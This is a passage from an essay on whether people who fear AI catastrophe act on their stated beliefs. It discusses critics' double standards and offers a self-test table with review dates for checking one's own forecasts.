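Lena's critic wrote down the expected conduct before looking, but many critics choose it afterwards. If a person who fears AI saves money, these critics say a real believer would have spent it. If the person spends it, they say a believer would have donated it, and if the person donates it, that a believer would have gone on hunger strike. Suppose critics might demand any of ten things, and a sincere believer has an even chance of doing each, independently of the others. The chance that the believer fails at least one demand is 99.9%, so a critic who chooses the demand afterwards could find a failure in nearly every such believer.

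Another mistake is to demand consistency only of opponents. If the average correlation between belief and conduct is as low as 0.17, critics must also hold many beliefs that they don't act on. A sceptic who says the risk is practically zero should be willing to bet heavily against AI accidents, but may decline for reasons they would call excuses in someone else. People who warn about AI make the same mistake when they explain their own ordinary lives by saying they could make little difference, but reject a laboratory employee's argument that someone else would do the job.

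People on both sides also treat sincerity as evidence of truth, although Harold Camping's followers seem to have sincerely believed a prophecy that failed. Experts' expectations can be evidence if they formed them by studying the systems and would have changed them had the findings been different. Their willingness to suffer for those expectations doesn't make the evidence stronger.

### Testing your own belief

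People can examine their own private conduct, which critics rarely see. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues for a concept of belief that requires matching conduct, partly because this concept encourages people to examine themselves.

One way to do this is to write down, before looking at your bank statements or diary, what you would do differently if the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years were 1%, 10% or 50%. Here is how someone in Lena's position might answer. The savings entries come from the model, and the others are invented.

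| | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pay saved | 25% | 22% | nothing |
| Donations to reduce the risk | none | 2% of income | 10% of income |
| Work | no change | find out whether my skills are any use | apply for a job that would help |
| The long trip I keep postponing | at retirement | within ten years | next year |
| Chance that AI causes a billion-dollar accident by the end of 2028 | 1% | 5% | 30% |

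You can then compare the columns with what you did last year. A row with the same entry in every column can't help you tell which probability you act on, so you can cross it out. Because you may be tempted to write down what you already do, a friend could fill in a second copy for someone of your age and income. If you say 50% but your year looks like the 1% column, you can check the seven explanations, starting with what you do when nobody would find out. You can fix a mismatch by changing either how you live or the number you give other people.

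It also helps to set a date for reviewing the prediction. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from 2025, asks people who fear AI to reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 seems much as it did in 2025. A commenter replied that most people don't expect anything terrible by then, so an ordinary 2028 would hardly count against them. The commenter's point holds up numerically. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years should put the chance of reaching January 2028 without one at 99%, and someone who gives 50% should put it at 93%.

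An event like the accident in the last row is a better occasion for reviewing a forecast. If the accident happens by the end of 2028, the odds of the 50% column against the 1% column rise thirtyfold. If it doesn't, they fall by about 30%. Someone whose figure stays the same whether or not the accident happens probably wasn't using it to predict anything.
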